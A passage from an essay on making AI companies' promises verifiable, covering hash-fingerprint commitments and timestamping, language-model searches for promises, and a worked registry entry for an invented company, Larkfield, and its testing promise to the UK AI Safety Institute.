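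The function must also make it infeasible to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Otherwise a company could prepare a strong promise and a weak one in advance, and later reveal whichever suited it. For a good 512-bit function, finding such a pair would also take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. SHA-1, an older function, fails this test. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. AI models have since found further attacks on SHA-1, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*.

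#### Fixing the date

Anthropic already uses this method for security flaws that its models find in other people's software. Its disclosure ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Before the company tells a software project about a flaw, the ledger shows only a fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds details later, and readers can check them against the fingerprint. If it withdraws an entry, the fingerprint and date stay in the ledger. The ledger could hold promises to testing institutes in the same way, but no AI company is known to publish fingerprints of its promises.

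The dates in the ledger don't reliably show when a fingerprint was first listed. In an earlier description, Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger*, the company promised to publish each fingerprint immediately after an outside firm validated the flaw. It now warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than when it calculated or first listed the fingerprint. If a promise were disputed, the useful date would be the date of the oldest copy of the ledger saved by an outsider.

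A company can get better evidence of the date from a timestamping service, which signs the fingerprint together with the time. Outsiders then have to trust the service and its signing key. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof*, a draft technical specification from September 2026, describes an alternative in which the company places the fingerprint in a public ledger that no single authority controls. The fingerprint's position in the ledger shows that the text existed before a certain time. Commercial services offer something similar. CommitProof's *Commit reveal scheme* describes one that lets anyone with the text, the salt and the ledger entry's reference number check the text against the fingerprint.

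Signed timestamps became less dependable in December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, telling people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Many timestamping services sign with one or the other, and someone who could forge a service's signature could make a new promise look old.

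The fingerprints themselves are probably safe. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards agency. One of those standards is built from the same families of hash functions that a company would use here. Still, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the episode as a reason to be ready to switch methods instead of trusting any single algorithm. At very little extra cost, a company could publish two fingerprints made by unrelated functions and get a new timestamp before an old one becomes doubtful.

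#### What a fingerprint can't prove

A matching fingerprint proves that a particular text existed by a certain date. It doesn't prove that the company sent the text to anyone, so both sides should sign it before fingerprinting it. A company could also publish the fingerprints of two contradictory promises and reveal only the more flattering one. The recipient can prevent this by publishing the agreed fingerprint too. The recipient can also keep a copy of the text in case the company refuses to reveal it, and their confidentiality agreement should allow the recipient to reveal that copy in a dispute.

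Above all, a fingerprint doesn't show whether the company kept its promise. If OpenAI and Epoch AI had written down their oral agreement about FrontierMath and published its fingerprint, they could later have proved whether the agreement covered only training on the problems or also using them to compare models. But outsiders still wouldn't have known what OpenAI did with the problems.

### Finding promises with language models

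Companies publish far more text than volunteers can read, but language models could search it cheaply. A model would copy every passage that might be a promise from blog posts, letters and transcripts, along with the speaker, the date and a link. It should also keep whatever prompted each promise, as Chen and Gurevych did in their peer-review study, because Altman's answers to senators, for example, make little sense without the questions. A second pass could sort the passages into promises, plans, opinions and claims of fact. A recipient of promises could run the same search on its own emails, which outsiders can't see.

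People would then have to check the results, because promises are rare. Suppose a year of one company's public statements contains 50,000 sentences, of which 200 are promises. A model that finds 90% of the promises and wrongly flags 1% of the other sentences would return 180 promises and 498 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its list would be correct. One person could easily read 678 sentences, but not 50,000. The 20 promises the model missed are a bigger problem, because nobody would know to look for them. Chen and Gurevych acknowledge that their method misses implied promises and sometimes splits or merges separate ones.

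Judging whether a company kept a promise is harder than finding the promise. Even in peer review, where the final papers are public, a single model's verdict was unreliable. If three models were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time. But they would often make the same mistakes, so the vote would help less. A model may also treat missing evidence as a breach, or have no record that the recipient privately waived a term. Using a company's own model to judge that company would also be awkward.

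Chen and Gurevych recommend letting authors answer each automated finding by pointing to the promised change, explaining why it is missing, or reporting that the system made a mistake. A registry could give companies the same options and publish their answers. A person should make and sign the final decision, because an accusation of breaking a promise can do real damage and the company needs someone to take its objections to.

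### A registry entry for the UK testing promise

If we filled in a registry entry from the public record of the 2023 announcement on testing with the UK's AI Safety Institute, most of it would be blank. For the entry below, we assume that an invented company, Larkfield, confirmed a clearer version of the announcement in a letter.

| Field | Entry | Real or invented |
|---|---|---|
| Who promised | Larkfield | Invented |
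| To whom | The UK's AI Safety Institute | Real body, invented dealings |
| Original statement | Governments and companies will "work together on testing" new models before release (2 November 2023) | Real |
| Confirmed promise | "We will give the institute access to each new model at least 14 days before public release" (15 January 2024) | Invented |
| Models covered | Every release with a new version number | Invented |
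| Conditions | No government order prevents access | Invented |
| Evidence | The institute's access log, plus a note from Larkfield within a week of release giving the start date, the version and whether safeguards were on | Invented |
| Owner | Ines Falk, head of external testing; deputy, Tom Oduya | Invented |
| Who can release Larkfield | The institute's director, in writing | Invented |
| Changes | 60 days' notice, with reasons | Invented |
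| Copies | Larkfield, the institute and a public web archive | Invented |
| Next review | At each release, and every 1 July | Invented |
| Status | Pending | Invented |

Everything that follows is invented too, except the renaming of the institute. Larkfield releases its L-2 model on 12 June 2024. According to the institute's log, access began on 27 May, 16 days earlier. Larkfield publishes its note two days after the release. Falk records the promise as "kept" for L-2 and adds a new line for the next model, because keeping the promise for one release doesn't mean Larkfield will keep it for later ones.

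Larkfield then plans to release L-3 on 4 November, so the institute is due access by 21 October, but Larkfield's secure testing system won't be ready until 28 October. Falk tells the institute this on 18 October and asks it to accept a shorter test. The director agrees in writing to ten days for this model only, and Larkfield postpones the launch to 7 November. The registry now shows the 14-day term for L-3 as "released" and the ten-day term as "kept", with the director's letter attached. If Larkfield had launched on 4 November without asking, the institute would have had only seven days, and the status would have been "broken" regardless of the reason for the delay.

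In January 2025 Falk leaves for a rival. Oduya takes over as owner, signs the entry and writes to the institute. The next month the government renames the institute the AI Security Institute, and Larkfield's usual contact there moves to another department. Oduya adds the new name and asks for a new contact. In March the product team schedules L-3.5 for 15 April and calls it "just an update". Following the release checklist, the team goes to Oduya, who sees that L-3.5 is covered because it has a new version number. Access begins on 31 March, a day before the deadline.

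Larkfield publishes the date, but the institute hasn't yet confirmed it. The registry can mark the promise as "kept" on Larkfield's word, provided it shows that the evidence so far comes only from the company. The entry also doesn't mention that Larkfield never promised to act on the test results. The company could therefore release a model that the institute considered dangerous and still have a perfect record.

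### Objections

If every promise goes into a public registry with a deadline, a company's lawyers may advise it to promise nothing, since clear written terms are easier to enforce in court. But companies make promises to get things they want, such as an institute's expertise or a government's goodwill, and recipients can insist on written terms in exchange. The registry entry can also state whether the parties intend the promise to be legally binding. Some executives would still stop giving assurances, including some sincere and useful ones. However, a recipient is often worse off relying on an assurance that the company wouldn't put in writing than having none.

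Registries can also reward easy promises. A company that promises ten blog posts and publishes them all scores 100%, while one that promises five difficult security measures and completes three scores 60%. The best remedy is to avoid reducing a company's record to one percentage. Chen and Gurevych sort unfulfilled promises by how serious the omission is and how hard the work would have been, and a registry could rate every promise this way. It could also list important measures that no company has promised, so that a short, easy list doesn't look complete. People would disagree about the ratings, but they could see and challenge them.

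The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't see inside a company. No registry will show the public how a company divides its compute or guards its model weights. An auditor can see more, and sometimes the recipient can too, as when the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team knew how much compute they had. Companies can also disclose more about security than most do, since at least one company had published enough to meet each of Wang and colleagues' indicators on model weights. But even an auditor may be unable to fully verify a promise not to do something, such as training on a set of problems, because the company would have to show that no copy of the problems reached any training run.

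Such a promise can be worth recording even if its status stays "unknown" for years. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* suggests that even aspirational commitments, or ones made for marketing, could give employees leverage to push for action. An engineer who sees problems in a training set is more likely to object if the company's promise is in a registry than if only a former employee remembers it.
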